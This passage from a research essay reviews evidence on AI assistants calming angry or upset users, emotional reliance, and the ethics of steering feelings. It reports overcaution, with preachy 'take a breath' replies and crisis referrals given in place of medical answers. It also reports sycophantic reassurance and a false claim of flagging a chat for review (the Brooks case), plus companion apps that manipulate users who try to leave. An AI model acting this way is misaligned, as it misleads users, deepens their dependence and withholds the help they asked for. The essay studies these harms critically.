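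The same study shows that text conveys arousal poorly. PAIR's estimates of how pleasant participants felt correlated with their own ratings at .67, but its estimates of their arousal correlated at only .24. After the guided conversation, it rated their arousal 1.1 points lower than they rated it themselves. Some of the arousal it missed may have been excitement rather than agitation, since the measure covers both. Even so, an assistant with the same bias could conclude that the employee had calmed down when they were about to press send.

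Participants also noticed errors in the other direction. Eight of the 19 said PAIR misjudged how strongly they felt. One said it exaggerated her emotions, and another said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad".

### Coping later

The clearest evidence of a benefit that outlasts the conversation comes from a study of breakups. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel and Schimpf (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults who had been through a breakup to either one session with a chatbot that reframes beliefs about the breakup or a survey alone. A week later, distress on a standard breakup scale had fallen by about 5.4 points more in the chatbot group, a fairly large difference (0.7 standard deviations among those who completed the study). An exploratory follow-up found a smaller advantage after a month.

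The trial makes it likely that something about the session helped. It can't show that the AI's reframing did, because the control group had no comparable chance to write about the breakup and no reason to expect to feel better. The result also may not apply to the employee, who has to work with the manager on Monday, whereas a breakup is already over.

In the evenings, Quan and colleagues asked participants whether they had tried PAIR's earlier suggestions. Of 44 answers, 24 described trying the suggestion with a good result and eight said they had not tried it. The successes were modest, such as relieving a headache by taking a break from the screen. Suggestions failed when they did not fit the person's circumstances, such as a matcha at five in the morning.

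Results over several weeks are weaker. In Shimgekar and colleagues' study, perceived stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 on a 40-point scale among the ring wearers, whose chatbot could use their sleep and heart data, and from 22.4 to 21.6 among those without rings. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the researchers had not assigned people at random. *Moodie* (2026) was a small study of people troubled by the fear of missing out. Participants blamed themselves less and ruminated less after a week with either of two chatbots, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

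Quan and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials of AI support, which found short-term improvements in symptoms of depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less. Heinz and colleagues' 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot trained on expert-written dialogue, also lasted eight weeks, with four weeks of daily use and four of use on demand. Trials like these test whether a course of treatment reduces lasting symptoms. They provide little evidence about whether a ten-minute conversation stops somebody from doing something rash, since an assistant could be good at one but not the other.

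### The objection that co-regulation needs a body

Momentous Institute, which publishes mental health guidance, argues that co-regulation "only happens through real human connection". It says that a calm person's voice, face and physical presence slow the other person's breathing and heartbeat, and that their nervous systems synchronise. On this view, a chatbot can offer validation at most, because it has no nervous system and the conversation does not affect it emotionally.

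The objection is correct about co-regulation in the strict, two-way sense, and better replies from the assistant would not change this. A company would mislead users by claiming that its assistant co-regulates with them in this sense.

Experiments can test whether an AI can co-regulate in the looser sense, even though it has no heartbeat. Crisis texters often feel better without seeing or hearing their counsellor, but a defender of the objection could reply that they know a person is there. The experiments on labels test this reply fairly directly, because they keep the words the same and change only who people believe wrote them. In Li and Shih's experiment, plain reframing lowered anger by 1.24 points when people thought it came from a human and by 0.92 points when they were told it came from an AI. Believing in a human partner helped, but most of the improvement did not depend on it. In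 Raveendhran and Foulk's simulations, people were more anxious when they believed their partner was human, perhaps because a partner who can sympathise with them can also think less of them.

These experiments all took place at a distance, so they can't rule out that physical presence helps in ways words can't. A friend sitting next to the employee might calm them far more than any message. An assistant would then have good reason to ask whether someone is around, but not to withhold comfort at two in the morning when nobody is. Momentous Institute itself accepts that a chatbot can give some relief to someone who can't sleep.

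### Whether the assistant stays steady

Human carers need to stay calm themselves, so it matters whether an assistant's replies change when a user is hostile.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, found that GPT-4o improved its writing more after praise or anger than after neutral requests. Participants asked it to write a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints about one of its products. They then asked twice for improvements while praising the model, expressing anger at it, telling it to be ashamed or staying neutral. Raters who did not know which tone each participant had used scored the improvement from 1 to 5. The scores averaged 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger, 3.32 after blame and 2.84 after neutral requests, but the difference between blame and neutral was not significant.

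A change in the model's advice would be more worrying. In a second task, participants asked whether the company should warn its customers if the warning might destroy the company and cost 200 jobs. The weight the replies gave to the public and the company seemed to vary with the user's tone, but the overall differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper also reports them inconsistently. According to the abstract, anger made the model put less weight on the company's interests, but the results section attributes that effect to blame and reports that anger made the model put less weight on the public interest. A better test is needed, because an assistant should not judge the employee's plan differently depending on how angrily they describe it.

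The raters did not score whether the replies became heated, and the participants had been instructed to be angry, so the experiment can't show whether a model stays calm with someone who is really enraged. It also can't show what changed inside the model. That would require interpretability research, which studies the internal computations that produce a reply. To establish that an internal pattern associated with anger affects behaviour, researchers would need to strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the replies changed.

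The participants' own behaviour may have changed too. After the tasks, they wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it. The difference may be due to the praise as much as the blame, but an employee who insults an assistant could plausibly take the same tone with colleagues afterwards.

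It is also unclear how calm an assistant needs to sound. Li and Shih told the validating version of their chatbot to match the intensity of the participant's feelings and use exclamation marks, nearly the opposite of what a carer would do. Anger still fell more than with the neutral version. Written excitement may be less contagious than an agitated face, or the validation may have outweighed its effect. Matching someone's intensity also requires judging it correctly. The PAIR user who felt that the assistant exaggerated her emotions began to soften her wording to prevent this, which would make her feelings even harder for the assistant to judge.

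Steadiness also means not getting tired. Bergner and colleagues expected human supporters, but not language models, to withdraw from people facing the worst abuse. The models' replies were more consistent, but laypeople and professionals also wrote more empathic replies to the severe comments than to the mild ones. Each layperson wrote only one reply and each professional three, so compassion fatigue had little time to develop. Bernays and colleagues allowed only two follow-up messages per task. Neither study could show how a model responds after an hour of abuse, though developers can now test this with simulated users.

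## Human-like design and emotional reliance

An assistant that is available at any hour and never loses patience may calm a user, and may also become the first place they turn the next time something goes wrong. That habit is not harmful in itself, but it becomes emotional reliance when the attachment comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Critics worry most about anthropomorphic design, meaning choices that lead people to treat a system as human-like, because these choices could make an assistant more calming but also harder to stop using.

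| Design choice | How it could calm someone | How it could strengthen attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | A slow, even tone may settle a listener | Speaking feels like company, so people may talk for longer |
| Persona | A familiar character responds predictably | The user may want that character and no other |
| Stated feelings | "I'm worried too" may make the user feel less alone | The user may feel responsible for the assistant |
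| Memory | The user need not explain the manager again | The assistant may seem to know them better than friends do |
| First-person care | "I'm here for you" may reassure someone isolated | No friend can promise to be available at every hour |

Users' accounts illustrate some of these effects. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), someone who had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with one chatbot acknowledged that talking to a single, consistent companion had deepened their attachment. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a user in a romantic relationship with a chatbot called Alaric, whose expressions of care may have reinforced the user's reliance on it. The user told Alaric that "it hurts to see you remain stuck". A user who feels this way worries about the chatbot's troubles as well as their own.

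A chatbot that says it cares about a user can also come between that user and other people. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) quotes US Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family testified that the chatbot told Adam his brother knew only the side of him that Adam let him see, whereas it had seen everything and was "Still your friend."

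An assistant with no name, voice or stated feelings could still encourage reliance just by listening well. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes how affirming, non-judgmental replies lead people to disclose more, which builds reliance.

### A month with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment on these questions came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or a more expressive and responsive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (such as distress at being separated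 from the chatbot) and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences).

| Comparison | Result after four weeks | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | Slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use | Yes, but adjusted for time spent |
| Personal against free choice of topic | Slightly more loneliness, slightly less dependence and problematic use | Yes, but adjusted for time spent |
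| More daily use against less | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, less time with people | No |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | Less time with people, more dependence and problematic use | No |

The results for heavy use are the hardest to interpret, because lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot for longer. Participants' use ranged from one to 28 minutes a day. On average, they were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group that went without AI, so the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as the holidays.

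People randomly assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, so the design itself increased use. The analysis adjusted for time spent, so it leaves out any harm the voice caused through longer use. The benefits it found were also small, with the engaging voice lowering dependence by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

Fang and colleagues conclude that more human-like design does not necessarily worsen outcomes. Their results support this for voice, but the text version was also human-like, giving empathetic responses in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. The experiment therefore compared ways of delivering warmth more than it tested the effect of warmth itself.

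Shi, Fang and colleagues also report that, over the month, preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% among participants assigned personal topics, while preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics. This is stronger evidence than the link with heavy use because topics were assigned at random, though stated preferences may not predict behaviour. Participants assigned personal topics also had slightly lower dependence scores than those free to choose their topics, so people can come to prefer an AI listener without feeling that they need one.

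Many of these users were not looking for emotional support. In an example from Shi, Fang and colleagues that resembles the employee's case, a worker asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* likewise reports that AI support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it.

The companion study *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode, of whom 1,743 were among its heaviest users and the rest came from a random sample. Both groups said ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call it a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a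 friend. Respondents chose to answer a pop-up on the website, so they may not be typical.

The researchers also ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, without anyone reading them. Most users' conversations were fairly neutral or practical, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a separate sample, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. The trial found the reverse, probably because people outside the trial choose voice when they want to talk about themselves. Data from ordinary use could therefore make voice seem more emotionally involving than it is.

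### Making the same model more or less friendly

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested human-likeness more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user, then strengthened or weakened it by set amounts. The model joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and acted invested in the user when the direction was most strengthened, and was cold and formal when it was most weakened.

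In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. The table gives the average difference between the friendlier and the more formal versions.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points out of 100 |
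| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference |

The small lift in mood faded with repetition. People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging at first, but only four points more by the twentieth session. A developer who relied on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people like a friendly model in the long run.

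Attachment was strongest when friendliness was set to 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and weaker at 1. The typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3, so developers who make their models slightly friendlier could bring them closer to the level that produced the most attachment.

Memory had little effect on attachment in this trial, at least over a month, which gives little support to Shi, Fang and colleagues' proposal that regulators limit what assistants remember across emotionally supportive conversations. Friendly versions seemed more personal to users even when the assistant could not see their previous chats.

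Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimate that a friendlier model used for emotional conversations would produce one extra case for every 11 people. They measured wanting as sadness when conversations ended, which rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. This sadness is much milder than what doctors call addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

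An AI companion may take longer than a month to displace friends. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing. Spending less time with people in person accounted for much of this association.

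The associations were weak. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to the app. The study can't show that the app caused the withdrawal, but it makes displacement plausible and gives developers a reason to check for it.

### When the user says goodbye

Once the employee has agreed to leave the email until morning, an assistant can help most by letting them go to bed. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure 37% of the time on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The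 sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

The researchers then asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, after which people could leave or continue.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A calm farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
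| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. One person, whose companion had pretended to hold them by force, offered to come back after eight that evening.

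The results show that people extend ordinary manners to software, which a developer can exploit. But a delay of a minute and a half is not emotional reliance, and in another experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app. The audit did not cover general assistants, but one that ended every comforting reply with another question could also keep the employee up, though more gently.

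### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

A warm manner can also affect an assistant's accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, whereas the warm one sympathises and agrees.

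Training models to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger did not significantly add to the average increase, so the problem may be worse for a grieving user than for an angry one. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

To check that training in general wasn't the cause, the researchers trained some models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. The journal version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), extends this check to GPT-4o. The cold models did about as well as the original models or better.

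Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained three small models on a larger set of the same kind of conversations, leaving the replies in their original tone. These models still got worse, often at least as much as the warm versions. The researchers attribute the decline to the mismatch between the long, casual chats used in training and the short test questions. When they used training examples that resembled the tests, most of the decline disappeared.

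This is a serious objection, because the original study never trained a model on the unaltered replies. But a mismatch alone does not easily explain why cold replies to the same conversations did no harm. The cold replies may have done no harm because they are short and direct, like the answers the tests require.

The rebuttal's own results also show that warmth is partly to blame. Even with well-matched examples, training for constant warmth lowered honesty scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Scores fell from 0.50 to 0.27 in Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 in Qwen and from 0.68 to 0.55 in DeepSeek. Models trained to vary their tone with the task scored higher, at 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62 respectively. Constant warmth did not increase sycophancy, but the untrained models already agreed with users more than 93% of the time on the sycophancy test, so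 there was little room for an increase.

The two studies suggest that warmth need not make a model less accurate, but that training it to be warm about everything can make it less honest. This fits Chi and colleagues' finding that comfort and endorsement were almost unrelated in GPT-5.6's replies. A developer can train a model to comfort bereaved users and be direct about facts, then test whether it stays honest when a user is upset.

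Emotional messages can also cause errors in the other direction. When Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. A frightened passenger with chest pain who got that response would be left without the medical answer they need.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to talk into harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such effect on a standard test of refusals. Cheung and Yang's proposed remedy, which closely resembles de-escalation training, was to rewrite the user's messages to be disagreeable and pair them with warm, calming replies.

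### Allan Brooks and the fiftieth reassurance

In May 2025, ChatGPT drew Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old man living in Toronto, into a delusion that lasted for weeks. Brooks had no psychiatric history, according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He had been using ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world.

With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed the conversations, which ran to more than a million words (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). ChatGPT told Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to report security flaws to the American government.

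Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. At one point he asked, "You're not just hyping me up, right?" Each reassurance probably relieved his doubt for a while, but it came from the source he was doubting. Repeating it gave him no new evidence, though it may well have felt as if it did. Ordinary reassurance can have the same effect, for example if an assistant tells the employee every night that the manager is plotting against them.

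An assistant should therefore treat a repeated request for reassurance as a sign that reassurance isn't working. It could ask what would show the belief to be wrong, or suggest asking someone outside the conversation. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks let go of his belief after about three weeks, helped by an outside opinion from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely reassured him again, saying it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. The Slovenian hospital course warned staff against such false promises, which calm people only until they find out the truth. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him.

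One case cannot show how often this happens, or whether Brooks would have become deluded without a chatbot. But the transcripts show that over several weeks, ChatGPT missed many chances to give a different answer that might have helped him.

### Does calming people weaken their ability to calm themselves?

Even honest, accurate comfort might do harm if people come to need it. People learn to handle anger partly by getting through it without help. For example, an employee might lie awake angry, not send the email they want to send, and find in the morning that the anger has eased. If an assistant helps every time, they lose that practice. People who rely on friends still get some practice because friends are sometimes asleep or busy, whereas an assistant is always available.

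The closest experimental support comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), in which 354 people worked on fractions, some with GPT-5 available and some alone. When the GPT-5 group lost the assistant, they did worse than the others and gave up more readily. But they had been able to type "answer?" and receive the solution, and nobody can give the employee calm that directly. The comparison works better for an assistant that supplies a new interpretation of the meeting than for one that asks the employee to find one.

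*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports a simulation in which an affirming chatbot lowered students' stress and also their self-reliance. The students were software, and the simulation's rules made those who depended on AI less likely to use the kinds of help that build self-reliance. The result therefore shows what follows if these assumptions are true, but adds little evidence that they are.

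Developmental psychology suggests the opposite. Children learn to calm themselves because adults first do much of it for them, which the Duke brief pictures as a carer filling the rest of the bucket. On this view, an employee who couldn't have waited until morning alone might manage to wait with help, notice that waiting worked, and try it alone next time. Menzel and Schimpf's breakup chatbot gives this some support, since its users were still doing somewhat better a month after a single session. But that trial measured distress, not whether people had become better at calming themselves.

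The main disagreement is about whether the help diminishes as the person improves. Carers expect to do less as a child grows, and they teach skills along the way. An assistant that soothes the employee the same way on the hundredth night as on the first doesn't fit this developmental account, so its makers can't use the account to defend it. The argument about lost practice is weaker against an assistant that coaches the employee and then helps less. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) proposes long-term research on emotional dialogue that sustains people's own capabilities.

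An experiment could separate the two accounts. Researchers would assign people who often lose their temper at work to one of three conditions for several months: an assistant that soothes them whenever they ask, an assistant that teaches skills and gradually offers less help, or a private journal. They would then take all three away, provoke everyone in the same way and measure how quickly anger and heart rate fell. If outside calming weakens people's ability to calm themselves, both assistant groups should recover more slowly than the journal group. If support builds that ability, the coached group should recover fastest. If only the soothed group recovered slowly, that would mean the style of help matters more than whether people receive any. Neither the MIT and OpenAI trial nor the work of Kirk and colleagues tested how well people calmed down alone.

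### A plain reply and an intimate one

The two replies below give the employee the same advice.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Being humiliated in front of colleagues is awful, and it makes sense that you're furious. You can't take back an email to the whole company. Save it without any addresses and look again at nine. Is there someone you could ring tonight?" |
| Intimate | "Oh, my heart hurts for you. I remember how he treated you last week, and I've been so worried. I'd never make you feel like that. Don't send it tonight, for me. Save it without any addresses and we'll look at nine. I'm here all night." |

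Both replies acknowledge the feeling, delay the email and set a time to return to it. Research on de-escalation and redirection gives some reason to expect these steps to help. The intimate reply adds a stated feeling, a memory, a comparison with the manager and a promise of constant company. Whether or not such claims are honest, they change the employee's reason for waiting. In the plain reply, the reason is that the email is irreversible, which will still be true the next time they are angry, whereas in the intimate reply, waiting is a favour to the assistant. The intimate reply also leaves out the suggestion of ringing someone.

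The evidence suggests the additions would calm the employee only a little more. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendlier models improved mood by 2.5 points out of 100 and increased sadness at parting by six. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone made no significant difference to how people judged their own conduct in a dispute. In the Reddit discussions that Huang and colleagues studied, users said they felt validated and steadied by systems they knew to be artificial. Li and Shih's chatbot reduced anger more when it claimed to share the user's feelings, but it was also validating those feelings at the same time.

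A plain reply should not be cold. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the neutral voice more often failed to offer support, and people who used it heavily did worse in some respects than heavy users of text. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 15.8% of those who chose to say goodbye to the coldest model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% among those who did so with the other models. The plain reply above keeps the sympathy without claiming a relationship.

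Nobody appears to have tested two such replies against each other on people who were angry at the time, and a user in real despair might need more warmth than these volunteers did. For the employee, the plain version is the better default because the benefit it gives up was small and faded within a month, and because it gives them a reason to wait that they can use without the assistant.

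## Whether an assistant may steer a user's feelings

The employee asked for help with an email. Even a plain, honest reply that calms them serves a goal they never mentioned. The moral case for calming them anyway has four premises:

1. Every reply to an upset person affects how they feel.
2. No reply is therefore neutral, and that includes refusals and purely practical answers.
3. Where developers cannot avoid influencing someone's feelings, the influence should serve that person by the person's own standards.
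4. Calming an upset person usually does this.

If all four premises hold, developers should usually train assistants to calm upset users. The argument works well for someone about to do something they would regret, but it is a poor reason to calm everyone who is upset, because calm often doesn't help the person and sometimes mainly benefits someone else.

### Is any reply neutral?

Chatbots can mirror a user's emotions. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) compared the emotions in users' messages with those in chatbots' replies. The chatbots expressed less anger than the users overall, but angrier users got angrier replies. An assistant may therefore affect users' feelings even if its developer gave those feelings no thought.

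Silence may be close to neutral, since volunteers in Greville-Harris and colleagues' study did about as well with no response as with validation. But an assistant has to respond somehow. If it drafts a user's email in a flat tone, it brings the user closer to sending it and may seem to approve.

Someone could accept that every reply has emotional effects and still want the assistant to aim only at being accurate and useful. A doctor giving a diagnosis can't avoid affecting the patient, but this doesn't entitle the doctor to choose words that will keep the patient docile. Developers can answer that once they know one style leaves people angrier, keeping that style is also a choice. That is a good reason for them to pay attention to the effects, but it doesn't show that they should aim to keep users calm.

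### Influence the user does not notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It argues that the deeper harm is to the person's autonomy, beyond any money they lose. A good outcome therefore does not fully justify manipulation. If the assistant pretended that the draft would take an hour to prepare so that the employee would cool off, the employee would be right to object, even if they were grateful the next morning.

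In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) replies that manipulation can be completely open. He borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees what he is doing but still cancels the trip out of guilt. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be secret, a manipulative sales pitch would stop being manipulative as soon as the customer saw through it. On his account, people manipulate when they try to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons for it.

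These accounts suggest two tests for any calming reply. The assistant should be able to say what it was doing without spoiling the effect, and the reply should give the user a reason of their own. "You can't take back an email to the whole company" passes both tests. "Don't send it tonight, for me" passes the first test because it is open, but fails the second because it works through guilt or affection.

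A gentle tone is harder to classify, since it may calm the employee without giving them any reason to be calm. Klenk does not think manipulation is always wrong, and suspects it is often permissible when parents do it to young children, but that example does not transfer easily to software talking to adults. A gentle tone still seems acceptable because it leaves the employee free to decide, provided the assistant doesn't rely on it to win the argument.

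Validating a user's feelings requires more care than adjusting tone. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models become more sycophantic when the context is emotional. It warns that users who feel understood tend to keep talking, disclose more and eventually defer to the model's judgment. An assistant that validates users before redirecting them could exploit this tendency, so its advice has to be good enough to persuade someone who had received no sympathy.

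### The user asked for something else

Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor* reports that users complained of feeling "infantilized" when ChatGPT told them to take a breath or stop spiralling, although they had only wanted information. Some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges feedback that the previous model could be overcautious and preachy on sensitive topics. According to 9to5Mac, the older model could also make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and the update cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

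Defenders of calming can rightly reply that nobody gives separate consent to a shop assistant's polite manner, but some forms of calming are much easier to decline than others. The employee can easily ignore a suggestion to wait until nine, but not an assistant that withholds the draft until they seem calmer or brings up their feelings in every message.

Competent help with an email also includes mentioning that it will reach the whole company and can't be recalled. The assistant can say this once without special permission. If the employee still wants to send the email tonight, the assistant should help them write one that sticks to what happened. Other users come to the assistant to be calmed. One neurodivergent poster in the discussions Huang and colleagues studied found the conversation itself soothing. Consent is hardly an issue in such cases.

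### When anger fits the facts

Calming a user is hardest to justify when they are angry about a real wrong. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) criticises the common advice not to get angry because it makes things worse. Srinivasan imagines an unfaithful lover who tells their partner not to be angry because anger will only lead to more cheating. The lover may be right about the effect, but they ignore whether the partner has good reason to be angry, and saying this gives the partner a further reason.

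For Srinivasan, anger is apt when it is proportionate and motivated by a genuine moral wrong that the person knows about. She compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who recognised every injustice and felt nothing would be missing something, even if they always acted correctly. Victims whose anger would backfire therefore have to choose between responding fittingly to the wrong and improving their situation, a forced choice that Srinivasan calls "affective injustice".

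An assistant could avoid the problem by accepting the anger and discussing only the email. Srinivasan anticipates this response, noting that for many people a raised voice is part of being angry, as stinging rhetoric is for some writers and speakers. Permission to feel angry without acting angry may therefore be worth little. But waiting until morning only postpones the expression, and the employee can still send a furious email then. Srinivasan also accepts that angry rhetoric is not always justified overall, and says that defending apt anger does not mean defending violence.

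Srinivasan's main opponent is the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that anger normally includes a wish for the offender to suffer and so is never fitting. Srinivasan replies that someone betrayed by a friend may want only for the friend to recognise the hurt. An assistant could usefully apply her reply by asking the employee what they would want the manager to admit, which treats the anger as a complaint that might be correct.

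Srinivasan is also uneasy about urging people to stay angry, because this can treat them as tools for a cause. Her example is the parent of a young black girl who is regularly sexually harassed at school. The parent has good reason to tell her that her anger is right and to protect her from its consequences, but can't coherently advise both. An assistant knows much less than a parent. It can explain the likely consequences but should leave the choice to the user.

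### Whether expressed care is honest

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) that empathic AI in health care is either impossible or unethical. They cite studies in which patients disclosed more to doctors who seemed emotionally attuned to them, and followed treatment more closely when they trusted the doctor. That trust depended partly on whether the doctor seemed genuinely worried. These benefits rely on the patient's sense that somebody cares. They call a machine that produces this sense when nobody actually cares "manipulative and misleading". They also fear that calling such software empathic will lower what patients expect of people, even if the patients know they are talking to an AI.

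Critics of the psychologist Anat Perry quote her as saying, in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), that knowing an AI wrote the words destroys any sense that someone shares the recipient's feeling. She also argues that human empathy shows recipients that they matter because it takes time and effort.

Those critics, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), reply in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient believes about it, since a parent's empathy is valuable even to a child who doubts it. They add that attitudes to AI can change, and imagine an algorithm that treats one user as more important than anyone else. Their first point is fair, but it applies to an assistant only if the assistant has some empathy. The imagined algorithm would be worrying, given the evidence on emotional reliance.

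*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) offers a better reply to critics who say empathy requires felt emotion. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, so these critics ask more of a machine than the profession normally asks of its staff. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, add that people may benefit from expressions of empathy they know to be simulated, much as they become absorbed in a fictional character. But the researchers consider it dishonest to hide that the empathy comes from an AI, and they warn that unconditional empathy could encourage someone who wants to exploit the people close to them.

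Much of the disagreement fades if developers separate claims about the user from claims about the assistant. "It makes sense that you're furious" is a claim about the employee's situation and can be true whatever the assistant feels. "I'm worried about you" reports a feeling that nobody can currently confirm. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (2024) calls a reply that seems to share an emotional experience "untruthful", however well written it is. An assistant can leave out such sentences and still validate the user's feelings. Montemayor and colleagues accept that a tool like a smart journal could be worthwhile if it is honestly described as giving feedback on emotions.

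Perry's argument still applies after this change of wording, because no reply from an assistant can show the employee that someone gave up an evening for them. Nautilus reports that in one of her later experiments, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human response to an emotional experience when they could have had a chatbot's immediately. The other 60% were not, so many people evidently want something else from the exchange. Perry's argument gives the assistant a reason to suggest that the employee ring a friend.

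### One style for hundreds of millions of people

When friends advise an angry person, one may say to let it go and another to ring a lawyer, so their mistakes partly cancel out. A popular assistant's mistakes add up because it gives similar advice to everyone. Suppose ten million people a year took a complaint about work to the same assistant, and its calming style led one in fifty to drop the matter. Each conversation would look fine on its own, but employers would receive 200,000 fewer complaints a year.

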